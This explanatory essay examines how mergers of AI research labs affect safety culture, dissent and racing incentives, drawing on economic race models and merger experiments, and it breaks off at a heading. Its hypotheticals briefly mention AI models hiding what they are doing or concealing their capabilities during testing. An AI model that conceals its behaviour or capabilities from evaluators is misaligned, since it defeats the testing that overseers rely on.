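# How consolidating AI research labs affects safety culture and internal dissent

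## What consolidation, safety culture and dissent mean in an AI lab

Consolidation in the AI industry means bringing previously separate research groups under one management. A company can do this by merging with another lab, buying it, hiring most of its staff, or reorganising its own teams. Frontier AI labs train models at or near the limit of current capability, and their staff often disagree about how much testing a new model needs before release. Consolidation matters for safety because it can change who takes part in these disagreements and usually changes who makes the final decision.

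Suppose that a lab of 200 people, which usually tests a new model for three months, merges with a lab of 2,000 that usually takes three weeks. A year later, a researcher from the smaller lab finds that the next model sometimes hides what it is doing, and asks for two more months of testing. Before the merger, this objection would have reached a chief executive who shared the researcher's habits. Now it may stop with a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. The outcome also depends on whether that manager, the head of research, or only the board can overrule the objection. If the request is refused, the researcher has one fewer lab to move to. But the merged lab trains far larger models than the small one could, so an objection that succeeds there matters more.

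### Forms of consolidation

A merger of equals joins two organisations of similar standing. Pure cases are rare among frontier labs. The nearest is Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 from DeepMind and Google Brain, which already had the same parent company. In a purchase, one company takes control of another, as the rocket company SpaceX did with Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion.

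A company can hire most of a lab's staff without buying the lab itself, as Microsoft did with the start-up Inflection in 2024. In such deals, according to Aesop Academy (2026), the buyer also pays for a non-exclusive licence to the lab's technology, which compensates the investors without a merger filing, and the original company survives as a shell or winds down. An internal merger combines teams inside one company. OpenAI carried one out in July 2026, when its safety teams began to report to a new vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

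The legal form does not determine how the new owner runs an acquired firm. Management researchers usually describe the options with a scheme that Philippe Haspeslagh and David Jemison published in 1991. Angwin and Meadows explain and criticise it in *New Integration Strategies for Post-Acquisition Management*. The scheme classifies acquisitions by how much autonomy the acquired firm keeps and how much the two firms depend on each other's skills and resources. Under preservation, autonomy is high and interdependence is low, so the acquired firm keeps its own practices. Under absorption, autonomy is low and interdependence is high, and the buyer's organisation and culture replace those of the acquired firm. In a "symbiotic" acquisition, both are high, and the boundary between the firms dissolves gradually.

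The scheme rests on only seven acquisitions, and Angwin and Meadows doubt that its two dimensions vary independently. Their doubt matters for AI because a small lab that joins a large one to use its computing power can hardly keep interdependence low, so preservation may be hard to sustain. Preservation may also keep the small lab's three-month testing rule for that lab's own models without extending it to the buyer's. Absorption would normally end the rule, except in what the management writers Philip Mirvis and Mitchell Marks call a reverse takeover, a rare case in which the acquired company leads the integration and its habits spread to the buyer.

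Research on which integration approach works best offers little guidance on safety because it usually focuses on what creates value for the buyer. The Journal of Management Studies' *Strategy and Acquisitions* reports that entrepreneurial buyers do better with loose integration and market-oriented buyers with tight control. A buyer could act on that finding and still lose the people who would have objected to a dangerous release.

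### Safety culture and how to measure it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with speed or cost. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The group expected every organisation to answer, "But this is what we do already", so it asked for tangible signs, including a policy that safety overrides production schedules if necessary.

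A company usually has more than one culture. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a booklet on offshore oil and gas, observes that exploration and production staff in the same firm may approach risk differently, and that engineers may have more in common with engineers elsewhere than with their own managers. A cautious subculture is a group within an organisation that wants more evidence of safety before going ahead than the organisation as a whole requires. In the example above, the deal turned the 200 people from an organisation into a subculture.

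Surveys are the cheapest way to measure all this. They can be anonymous, and managers can compare scores across departments and years. But staff may read the same question differently, and where trust is low they may not answer candidly. Senior people also tend to have a more positive view than the workforce because, as the National Academies put it, "bad news does not readily travel upward". A merger that adds layers of management could widen that gap.

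A Dutch air force case suggests that a survey can badly misjudge safety culture. In 2013, members of a helicopter squadron answered 28 questions about their workplace. For each question, they chose the closest of five descriptions of behaviour, which ranged from an immature safety culture to a mature one and appeared in scrambled order. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, compared the answers with the accident investigation. The answers had indicated a very mature culture on the balance between safety and the mission and on rule-breaking, both of which the investigators named as causes of the accident.

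Antonsen had earlier made the same comparison in *Assessing Safety Culture* for Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation. Its staff took a survey in 2003, a year before a gas blowout, and the results again contradicted the investigations' findings. These are only two cases, and only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied. Both also start from an accident, so they cannot show how often a good score goes with a good record. They are still reason to be wary of a high score on its own. This caution applies directly to AI because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, refers auditors to much the same ladder of cultures, from "pathological" to "generative".

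The number of incident reports depends both on how many things go wrong and on how willing staff are to report them, so the reports are less objective than they seem. English regulators have used them to assess hospitals, and in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether a hospital's annual reporting rate indicates how safe it is. A fall in reports after a merger could mean that the merged organisation has become safer or that its staff have become afraid to report problems. Outsiders often don't even know how many reports an AI lab receives. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) points out that the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

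Official inquiries provide the most detailed evidence, because investigators can read internal messages and question people at every level. But investigators start after the damage is done, and knowing the outcome may make a decision that looked ordinary at the time seem reckless. They also seldom examine organisations where the same habits didn't lead to an accident.

Outsiders who study AI labs often rely on published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 50% for risk culture and 75% for "speak-up culture" based on its written framework. The evidence for the first score included a plan to survey employees about future AI capabilities, which is a forecasting exercise and is little evidence of how the company treats a worried engineer. A written policy can also stay the same after a merger even if all the managers who apply it are replaced.

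### Voice, exit and whistleblowing

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses open to people unhappy with an organisation. They can object from inside, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. A credible threat to leave gives an objection more weight, but when the most worried people go, those who remain have fewer allies. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024.

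How much workers risk by raising concerns depends largely on their reporting line, the chain of managers who set their pay, tasks and promotion. According to the National Academies, workers stay silent because they fear for their jobs, expect conflict or extra work, or doubt that anything will improve. All of these worries grow if the head of a product also manages the people who test it. The IAEA therefore wants large nuclear organisations to keep independent internal units that watch over safety and report to senior management. This ensures that senior management hears safety concerns, but it does not by itself give anyone an independent veto, the power of a person or body outside a project's reporting line to stop the project. At OpenAI, according to Fortune, the executive Mira Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, so the researchers could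 take their concerns to a senior executive but had no veto.

The reporting line also affects exit, since a manager who ignores objections gives people a reason to leave, and one who controls references and pay can make leaving harder. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the normal chain of managers, either inside or outside the organisation. Formal protection for it may be narrower than it sounds. The xAI framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* protects employees who approach government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", but a researcher who thinks three weeks of testing is too short would struggle to show an imminent threat. People can also disagree about whether an act was whistleblowing or misconduct, as happened when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI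 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, while they blamed its corporate interests.

### Less hurry, or fewer places for caution

Some expect consolidation to improve safety, and others expect it to harm it. The hopeful view is that labs with fewer rivals are under less pressure to hurry. A lab that delays a release risks losing customers and prestige to whoever goes first, while the danger from a rushed release falls partly on everyone else. In an illustrative calculation from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months with three competing labs and almost 28 with two. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and on the assumption that the industry's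 total danger at any given level of research effort is the same however many labs there are.

A more pessimistic view is that putting labs under one management leaves fewer places where caution can prevail. A cautious group that set release dates at its own lab has to persuade someone else once it is part of a larger company. Psychologists who study mergers find that the smaller or weaker partner often feels poorly represented in the combined group. *They (Don’t) Need Us* proposes that its members feel better represented when they believe the merged group cannot reach its goals without them.

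A simple example shows where the two views differ. Suppose that the managers of two labs, deciding independently, would each grant a safety delay 30% of the time. The chance that both labs delay is 9%, and the chance that at least one does is 51%. If a single management with the same inclination decides for both labs, each figure becomes 30%. The increase in the chance that both delay matters more if a catastrophe at any one lab would ruin all of them, as Gan assumes. The decrease in the chance that at least one delays matters more if a cautious lab's main value lies in setting an example, checking its rivals' claims or employing people who left them. The merged management may be more or less cautious than 30%, depending on whose managers end up in charge.

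Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs both expectations for an extreme case, merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper predicts less racing between Western companies, but perhaps not much less, because regulation could also slow separate companies and teams inside one project may race each other. It adds that rivals sometimes compete to look responsible, by publishing safety research or scrutinising one another's systems, and that a single project would leave fewer experts with a reason to expose malpractice. Its best guess, described as very uncertain, is that centralising would do net harm, mainly by concentrating power.

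Both expectations can be right about the same deal, since a merger may remove a reason to hurry and also silence the people who would have used the extra time. But not every form of consolidation tests both. OpenAI's internal merger and a rocket company's purchase of xAI didn't change the number of rival labs, so neither could ease competitive pressure by removing a competitor, and any effect on dissent had to come through management.

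### What other industries can and cannot show

Direct evidence on AI labs is recent and thin. The cases named above all date from 2023 or later, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from journalists, company statements and former staff with a grievance or a cause. It is very hard to show that a reorganisation caused safety researchers to leave, even when it is easy to see that they left after it.

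Older industries allow a better test, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in merged organisations with the change over the same period in similar ones that did not merge. Suppose that deaths per thousand patients fall by two at merged hospitals and by three at comparable unmerged ones. In a before-and-after comparison, the mergers would appear to have reduced deaths, but the difference-in-differences estimate is that they caused one extra death per thousand patients. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the mergers. It also needs many organisations with a common measure of harm, which hospitals can provide but a handful of frontier labs cannot.

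Such results should be applied to AI with care, most obviously because AI labs are regulated differently. The IAEA places legislation at the top of its scheme, backed by regulators with the staff, money and powers to act without undue interference. A nuclear plant remains subject to those regulators when its owners change. AI labs face some binding law, including in the European Union and California, but much of what restrains them is voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside audits but, as Gan notes, sets no penalties. A merger that did no harm in a closely regulated industry might therefore do more in AI, where safety depends more on a lab's own caution.

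Harm is also easier to count in other industries. Hospitals record deaths and aviation authorities record crashes, but the catastrophe that most worries AI safety researchers has not happened. Gan has to assume its probability, and works through the model at 75% and at 25%. The researcher who wants two more months of testing has the same difficulty, because they seldom have a casualty figure to show the manager.

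Staff mobility may help dissenters. An aircraft engineer with a family near the factory may have only one plausible employer, whereas AI researchers with scarce skills can often change labs or start one, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did in 2021. This makes leaving easier, and a threat to leave more believable, than in most of the industries with good data. The advantage is probably smallest for safety researchers who need access to unreleased frontier models, whose dissent matters most here. They can do their work at only a few companies, and every merger between those companies leaves fewer of them.

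## Economic models: do fewer labs mean less pressure to cut safety?

Researchers have built several models in which labs race to develop a powerful AI system, and in most of them, having fewer labs reduces the danger. These models are the strongest argument that consolidation improves safety, but the argument depends heavily on which labs merge and what the merged company does with its additional computing power.

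### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

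A team that cuts safety a little improves its chance of winning. How much it values that improvement depends on its "enmity", which the model scales from 0 (a rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The cut hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, because its victory is now more likely to end in disaster. With *n* evenly matched teams, each wins one time in *n*. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm to a team from cutting safety, while the improvement in its chance of winning stays the same.

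When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), where μ is the maximum capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.) If μ and *e* are both 1, three teams each choose a safety level of one third, and the probability of disaster is 67%. If two of them merge, the two remaining teams each choose one half, and the probability falls to 50%.

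Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. They also suggested joint projects to reduce enmity, because less enmity lowers the risk even if the number of teams stays the same. In their model, extra teams make the race safer in just one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

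### The contest and the shared danger

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds dates and probabilities to the same idea. Each lab in the model puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability.

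Labs go faster than they would jointly choose for two reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership. In Gan's figures, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of 33%. Second, they share the danger. A lab that speeds up alone raises the industry's danger by only one *N*th as much as all *N* labs speeding up together, and it considers its own loss from that increase but ignores the equal loss to its rivals.

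Gan then works out when a lab would accept one more month of delay. For one of three racing labs, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of its expected payoff, of which 0.25% comes from getting profits sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Danger can be measured in points, each of which lowers the chance of getting through the period safely by about 1%. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger, it delays only if a month's delay by every lab would remove about 8.3 points, or three times 2.75. Under a rule that binds every lab, all the danger is counted, and the 2.5% drops out because some lab wins the prize whatever the common pace. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it removes just 0.25 points.

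This difference explains why a period that lasts 18 months when three labs race would last 69 months under a common rule. That rule maximises the labs' own joint payoff and nearly stops capability research.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
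| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

### From three labs to two

A merger that reduces three labs to two raises the share of the danger that each lab takes into account from a third to a half. The value of arriving a month earlier barely changes, falling from 2.75% to 2.5%. A month's delay is now worthwhile for a lab if it reduces the danger by 5 percentage points (twice 2.5), down from 8.3. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the larger share. The probability of catastrophe falls by 22 percentage points, almost as much as under the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than a year.

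In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of two labs is more dangerous than each of three. In another version, each lab's danger is fixed regardless of how many labs there are, so the surviving labs count no larger a share than before. By Gan's formula, the saving they require from a month's delay falls only from 8.3 to 7.5 points, so they slow down much less than in the main version. Total risk still rises with each extra lab in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, because each lab adds its own danger. A merger in this version helps mainly by ending one of the two development programmes, so a merged company that kept both running would lose most of the benefit.

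Gan's model also keeps each lab's computing power fixed when the number of labs changes, whereas real labs often merge to pool it. In Gan's equations, doubling a lab's computing power makes its capability research about 41% faster. If the merged lab had twice the computing power and still spent 11% of it on capability research, it would finish in about 23 months instead of almost 28. But the merged lab might choose to slow down, and the model leaves out any help that more computing power might give its safety research, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

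The assumed 18 months and 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set how decisive the contest is so that labs would choose that share, so the model can't be evidence that labs race this hard. If the contest were half as decisive, three labs would take 29 months, slightly longer than two labs take in the main version.

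No strength of contest makes labs choose the assumed 50% when the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give medians of 5% to 10%, although they don't ask specifically about development at full speed. At a 25% probability of catastrophe, the model still works, but the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

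A common rule improves safety far more than a merger in this model, but it requires competitors to agree on how fast to develop, which may break competition law. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan would treat agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting them from antitrust law would be harmless. Even the regular meetings on standards promised in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. Merging labs need no such agreement, but a merger puts their prices as well as their research under one management. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't be used to weigh the gain in safety against the cost to customers.

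### What two firms do

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to modeling a merger that pools resources, because it compares industries that divide the same total resources among more or fewer firms. Each firm in the model splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

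When there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it reduces the risk if there are fewer firms than the critical number and increases it if there are more. The economists conclude only that consolidation can help in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

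Two firms may still race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at its own rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" by moving no faster than safety research.

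The firms' choice depends on the level of danger, for which the model has two cut-offs. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm.

- If the danger is below 0.5, lasting restraint is unstable. The firms' profits would grow faster by 0.5 if both raced, and the danger is too small to outweigh that.
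- Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. Both would do better by pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- Above 1, unlimited racing is unstable. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of 1, and the danger it avoids is now worth more than that.

Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its internal models for long enough can build a lasting lead before the other notices. Armstrong and colleagues, however, concluded that teams are safest when they know least about each other. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to how labs behave, since labs release new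 models every few months.

Fudenberg and Koh don't compare two firms with three, so their paper is not direct evidence for merging. But it shows that reducing the industry to two labs isn't enough if both believe the danger is small.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so, and all end up worse off than if none had. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem. A company is more likely to maintain safety if it trusts its rivals to do the same, gains a lot when everyone does, and loses little when a rival doesn't. It also helps if cutting safety brings little advantage and a general race would do great harm.

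Labs can trust each other more easily when there are fewer of them. Suppose a lab values the outcome at 10 if every lab is careful, 8 if it rushes while the others are careful, 4 if they all rush, and 0 if it is careful while any rival rushes. Being careful is then the better choice only if the lab is more than two-thirds sure that all its rivals will be careful too. If each rival has an independent 80% chance of being careful, being careful is the better choice for a lab with one rival but not for a lab with two, because the chance that both rivals are careful is only 64%.

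In 2018, as Askell and colleagues recount, OpenAI promised something close to a merger for this reason. It said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise covered only a rival that OpenAI considered careful, whereas a merger agreed for commercial reasons has no such condition.

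Askell and colleagues also ask why other industries where moving fast is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals, have not raced to the bottom. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. These pressures could restrain AI labs without a merger, though in 2019 they were weaker for AI than elsewhere. A merger might weaken them further, because a company that could keep out all competitors would probably have less commercial reason to invest in safety.

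In a race to the top, companies try to outdo one another on safety, partly by scrutinising one another. Forethought expects a single Western project to weaken this scrutiny. Rivals may also build safer systems to win customers, but only if customers want safety and can recognise it. Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can recognise it, since even developers struggle to predict how a complex model will fail. The argument that competition improves safety through scrutiny is more convincing than the argument that it does so through customer demand, because a competitor's engineers can spot dangers that a customer would miss.

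Forethought's warning that teams may race inside a single project is weaker. Teams in one company can compete for computing power and promotion, but they share the company's losses, and a manager can order them all to stop. The manager's attitude to safety therefore matters more, since there is no other lab to take a different view.

The effect of consolidation also depends on how foreign rivals respond. According to Forethought, pooling Western computing power might increase the US lead over China, leaving more time for a pause later. But China might respond by combining its own projects or trying harder to steal the resulting model. When a pause mattered most, it would also be politically difficult to stop a US project created to beat China. Forethought's best guess is that pooling would intensify the race. An ordinary merger between two companies would probably provoke a smaller reaction,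 but it would also increase the lead less.

### When only some labs merge

After most mergers, the remaining labs still compete. Even with only two labs in Gan's model, each requires a safety gain of 5 points to accept a month's delay, and 4.5 of those points are due to the contest for the prize. The probability of catastrophe is still 53%, compared with 6% under a common rule.

It also matters which labs merge, because a merger that lets followers catch up can be more dangerous than no merger. In another version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team knows every other team's capability. The leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The leader's safety level is 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%.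 If the two strongest labs merge and stay at 0.9, the gap doubles to 0.6 and the probability falls to 40%. If the two weaker labs merge and together reach 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the probability rises to 90%. Armstrong and colleagues didn't work out these cases, but the results follow from their formula.

A merger between the strongest labs has its own risk, because it leaves the others further behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment with a simplified two-player race, in which falling behind led to less safe development. If real labs respond the same way, those left out of a merger may become less careful.

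Labs can also reduce the pressure without merging, by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model by having every lab pledge to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing the race then matters less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the earlier example, the three labs had capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If they pledge half the prize and regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.625, and the probability of disaster falls from 70% to 52%. The pledge is difficult to enforce, however, because a winner that powerful might be able to ignore it.

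By a rough estimate from Gan's figures, merging a cautious lab into a rival also lowers the probability of catastrophe slightly more than keeping it independent. If one of three labs almost stops capability research on its own, the other two cut theirs only slightly, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If the cautious lab instead merges with a rival that keeps racing, two racing labs remain and the probability is 53%. But this comparison uses the version of the model most favourable to mergers and leaves out the other benefits of an independent cautious lab.

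All these models take the number of labs as given. In practice, researchers unhappy with a merger may leave and start a competitor, just as former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The new lab may be more careful than the one they left, but it would bring the number of rivals back up.

### Who decides inside the lab

Every model here treats a lab as a single decision-maker with a fixed goal. Askell and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, since companies consist of people who care about what their products do. To study something close to the worst case, they assume companies want only profit.

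The simplification leaves out much of what matters in a merger. In Gan's model, each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research. Raising this to 25% for all three racing labs lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs also spend more on capability research. Going from three labs to two has almost exactly the same effect. Researchers and managers argue about safety budgets, among other things. If a merger brings in managers who spend less on safety, it could lose some or all of the benefit of having fewer rivals. These models can't show how likely that is, because they don't include the people who would have to object to the lower spending.

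## Theory and laboratory experiments on a cautious minority in a merged group

In a merged lab, people who want more testing have to persuade colleagues and managers, many of whom came from the other lab. Economists have modelled parts of this process, and both economists and psychologists have reproduced parts of it in short experiments, mostly with students or people recruited online.

### Fewer places to go

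Hirschman's 1970 book on exit and voice drew on a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which stayed inefficient for years even though trucks competed with them for freight. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most forcefully, switched to trucks first. Their departure removed the strongest complaints, and it put little financial pressure on managers because public money covered the lost revenue.

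By this reasoning, merging labs might strengthen dissent, because worried researchers with nowhere else to work would stay and argue. But a merger also makes their threat to leave less credible. Suppose each rival lab has a 30% chance of having a suitable job for a particular safety researcher. A merger between two of four rivals reduces the chance of at least one job from 76% to 66%. A merger between the last two reduces it from 51% to 30%, so each successive merger lowers the chance by more. Research on hospitals suggests that mergers weaken workers' outside options.

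Which effect is larger probably depends on whether managers would mind losing the person. Managers who need a researcher to finish the lab's next model have to take a threat to leave seriously. They can ignore the threat if they would be glad to see a critic go, and in that case removing the option to leave keeps the critic at the lab without giving anyone a reason to listen.

Hirschman also described how an organisation can keep its critics and still neutralise them. Some officials in the Johnson administration doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts, and their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters. Their objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. A merged lab runs a similar risk if it keeps the smaller lab's safety team as its permanent source of objections.

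### What shared beliefs gain and cost

*Culture Clash* (2010), by the economist Eric Van den Steen, models culture as shared beliefs and values. In the model, managers who share their staff's beliefs delegate more and monitor less, because they expect the staff to decide as they would. People also put more effort into plans they believe in, coordinate faster and spend less time lobbying, but they experiment less and collect less information.

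These effects reverse when people within each merging firm share the same view but the two firms differ. Suppose everyone at one lab believes new models often hide what they can do, and everyone at another believes they rarely do. While the labs are separate, neither has much reason to run the experiment that would settle the question, because the first always delays release and the second never does. After a merger, the disagreement is within one firm, and the experiment becomes an obvious way to resolve it.

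This is a good argument that a merger could improve safety decisions even if it didn't slow the race between labs. But it works only while people in the merged firm still hold both beliefs and neither side can overrule the other. In the model, the merged firm also delegates less, so the decision would tend to move up to a senior manager. If that manager thinks AI models rarely hide anything, the experiment may never happen.

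The disagreement also has to be visible. In a later draft, *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) analyse why people may enforce norms that contradict their own beliefs, so that an organisation's norms drift away from what its members think. They find such norms more likely in attractive organisations. Frontier labs pay well and offer work that few other employers can, so a merged lab could contain many people who privately want more testing but frown on colleagues who ask for it.

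### When two groups use different words

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer created very simple cultures in the laboratory and then merged them. Their "firms" were pairs of students at the California Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Both students had the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, the experimenters showed one student, the manager, eight of the photographs in a particular order. The manager described them aloud, and the other student, the employee, had to pick out the same eight in the same order. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

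The first round took 249 seconds on average, and the twentieth took 48, because the pairs had invented a private shorthand. One pair initially used several sentences to describe a photograph of two men and a woman looking at charts on computers, and eventually just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same photograph "Guy hunching".

The experimenters then picked one firm at random to take over the other. A manager from the acquiring firm directed two employees, their old partner and a newcomer from the acquired firm. The average time jumped to 130 seconds in the first merged round, and both employees slowed down. Over the last five of ten merged rounds it was 61 seconds, still longer than the 52 seconds just before the merger. Performance fell in all 11 mergers. Five control groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the original pairs, so the extra person did not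 cause the slowdown.

Before the merger, the students predicted that the merged firms would take an average of 69 seconds, but they took 86. Of the 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic, even though the students had the full record of both firms' times and could earn up to $10 for an accurate forecast.

The students also blamed one another. On a nine-point scale of competence, the newcomers rated their old manager 6.7 and their new one 4.8. The acquiring firm's employees rated their manager as more competent than the newcomer, even though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job. This matters more for safety than the lost seconds, because a researcher who raises a concern in an acquired lab's vocabulary may seem incompetent. Misunderstandings may also last longer in a real lab. The students soon noticed when a description failed, because the employee couldn't find the photograph,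 but two teams could both call a model "fully tested" for months before anyone discovered that one meant three months of testing and the other three weeks.

A short task like this is good for isolating a cause because every pair had done the same task before merging. With real mergers, it is hard to know how the firms would have done on their own. But everyone in the experiment wanted the same result. Nobody gained from ignoring a warning, risked a career by giving one, or had to trade speed against danger, and Weber and Camerer list conflict of interest among the likely omissions. The experiment shows that groups with identical goals can misunderstand and blame each other, but not how groups behave when one wants to delay a product and the other wants to sell it.

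Weber and Camerer argue that their test is conservative because real cultures differ in far more than the names of pictures. That seems right about the initial confusion, but real firms also have years to recover from it. The students in their experiment could not quit or fire anyone. In contrast, the research they review found high turnover among managers of acquired firms, with no link to poor performance before the deal. Using students is a smaller worry, and at least one merger experiment, *Redesigning Teams and Incentives in a Merger*, also included managers.

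Unlike the students in the first experiment, participants in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010) could choose whether to merge. After developing a shorthand, they bid for the extra payment they would need to join a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined. This time the participants as a whole judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but the ones who joined were too optimistic, which Feiler and Camerer call an "organizational winner's curse".

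Suppose, for example, that joining costs each person $10 in lost earnings, and four people estimate the cost at $6, $9, $11 and $14. Their average estimate is correct, but the two with the lowest estimates join, and they expect an average cost of only $7.50. The two experiments therefore differ on whether people in general underestimate the trouble of merging, but both show that the people inside a merged group can be too hopeful about it. The shared finding may be more relevant to AI labs, because executives who propose a merger have selected themselves in much the same way.

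### Whose habits become normal

Merging firms often promise to treat each other as equals. The carmakers Daimler-Benz and Chrysler did so in 1998, when Chrysler was the most profitable car company in America. Weber and Camerer recount that Daimler's management was formal and structured and Chrysler's was freewheeling, and that the German side became increasingly dominant. Many key Chrysler executives and engineers left, and those who stayed joked that the "Chrysler" in "DaimlerChrysler" was silent.

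Psychologists explain this pattern with social identity, the part of people's self-image that comes from the groups they belong to. In a 2002 study, Daan van Knippenberg and colleagues surveyed two merged organisations. Staff of the dominant partner who had identified strongly with their old organisation tended to identify with the new one too. This link was weaker among staff of the dominated partner, for whom the merged organisation was less obviously a continuation of the old one. The more these staff saw the two partners as different, the less they identified with the merged organisation.

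If this holds for AI labs, the most committed members of a small, careful lab may transfer little of their loyalty to the merged lab. Hirschman expected loyalty to make people argue for longer before leaving, so a merger could shorten the time they spend trying to change things from inside. But if being needed makes the weaker partner feel better represented, as *They (Don't) Need Us* proposed, size isn't the only thing that matters. Safety researchers who run a test that every release needs are in a stronger position than an equal number who write advice.

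### A release committee drawn at random

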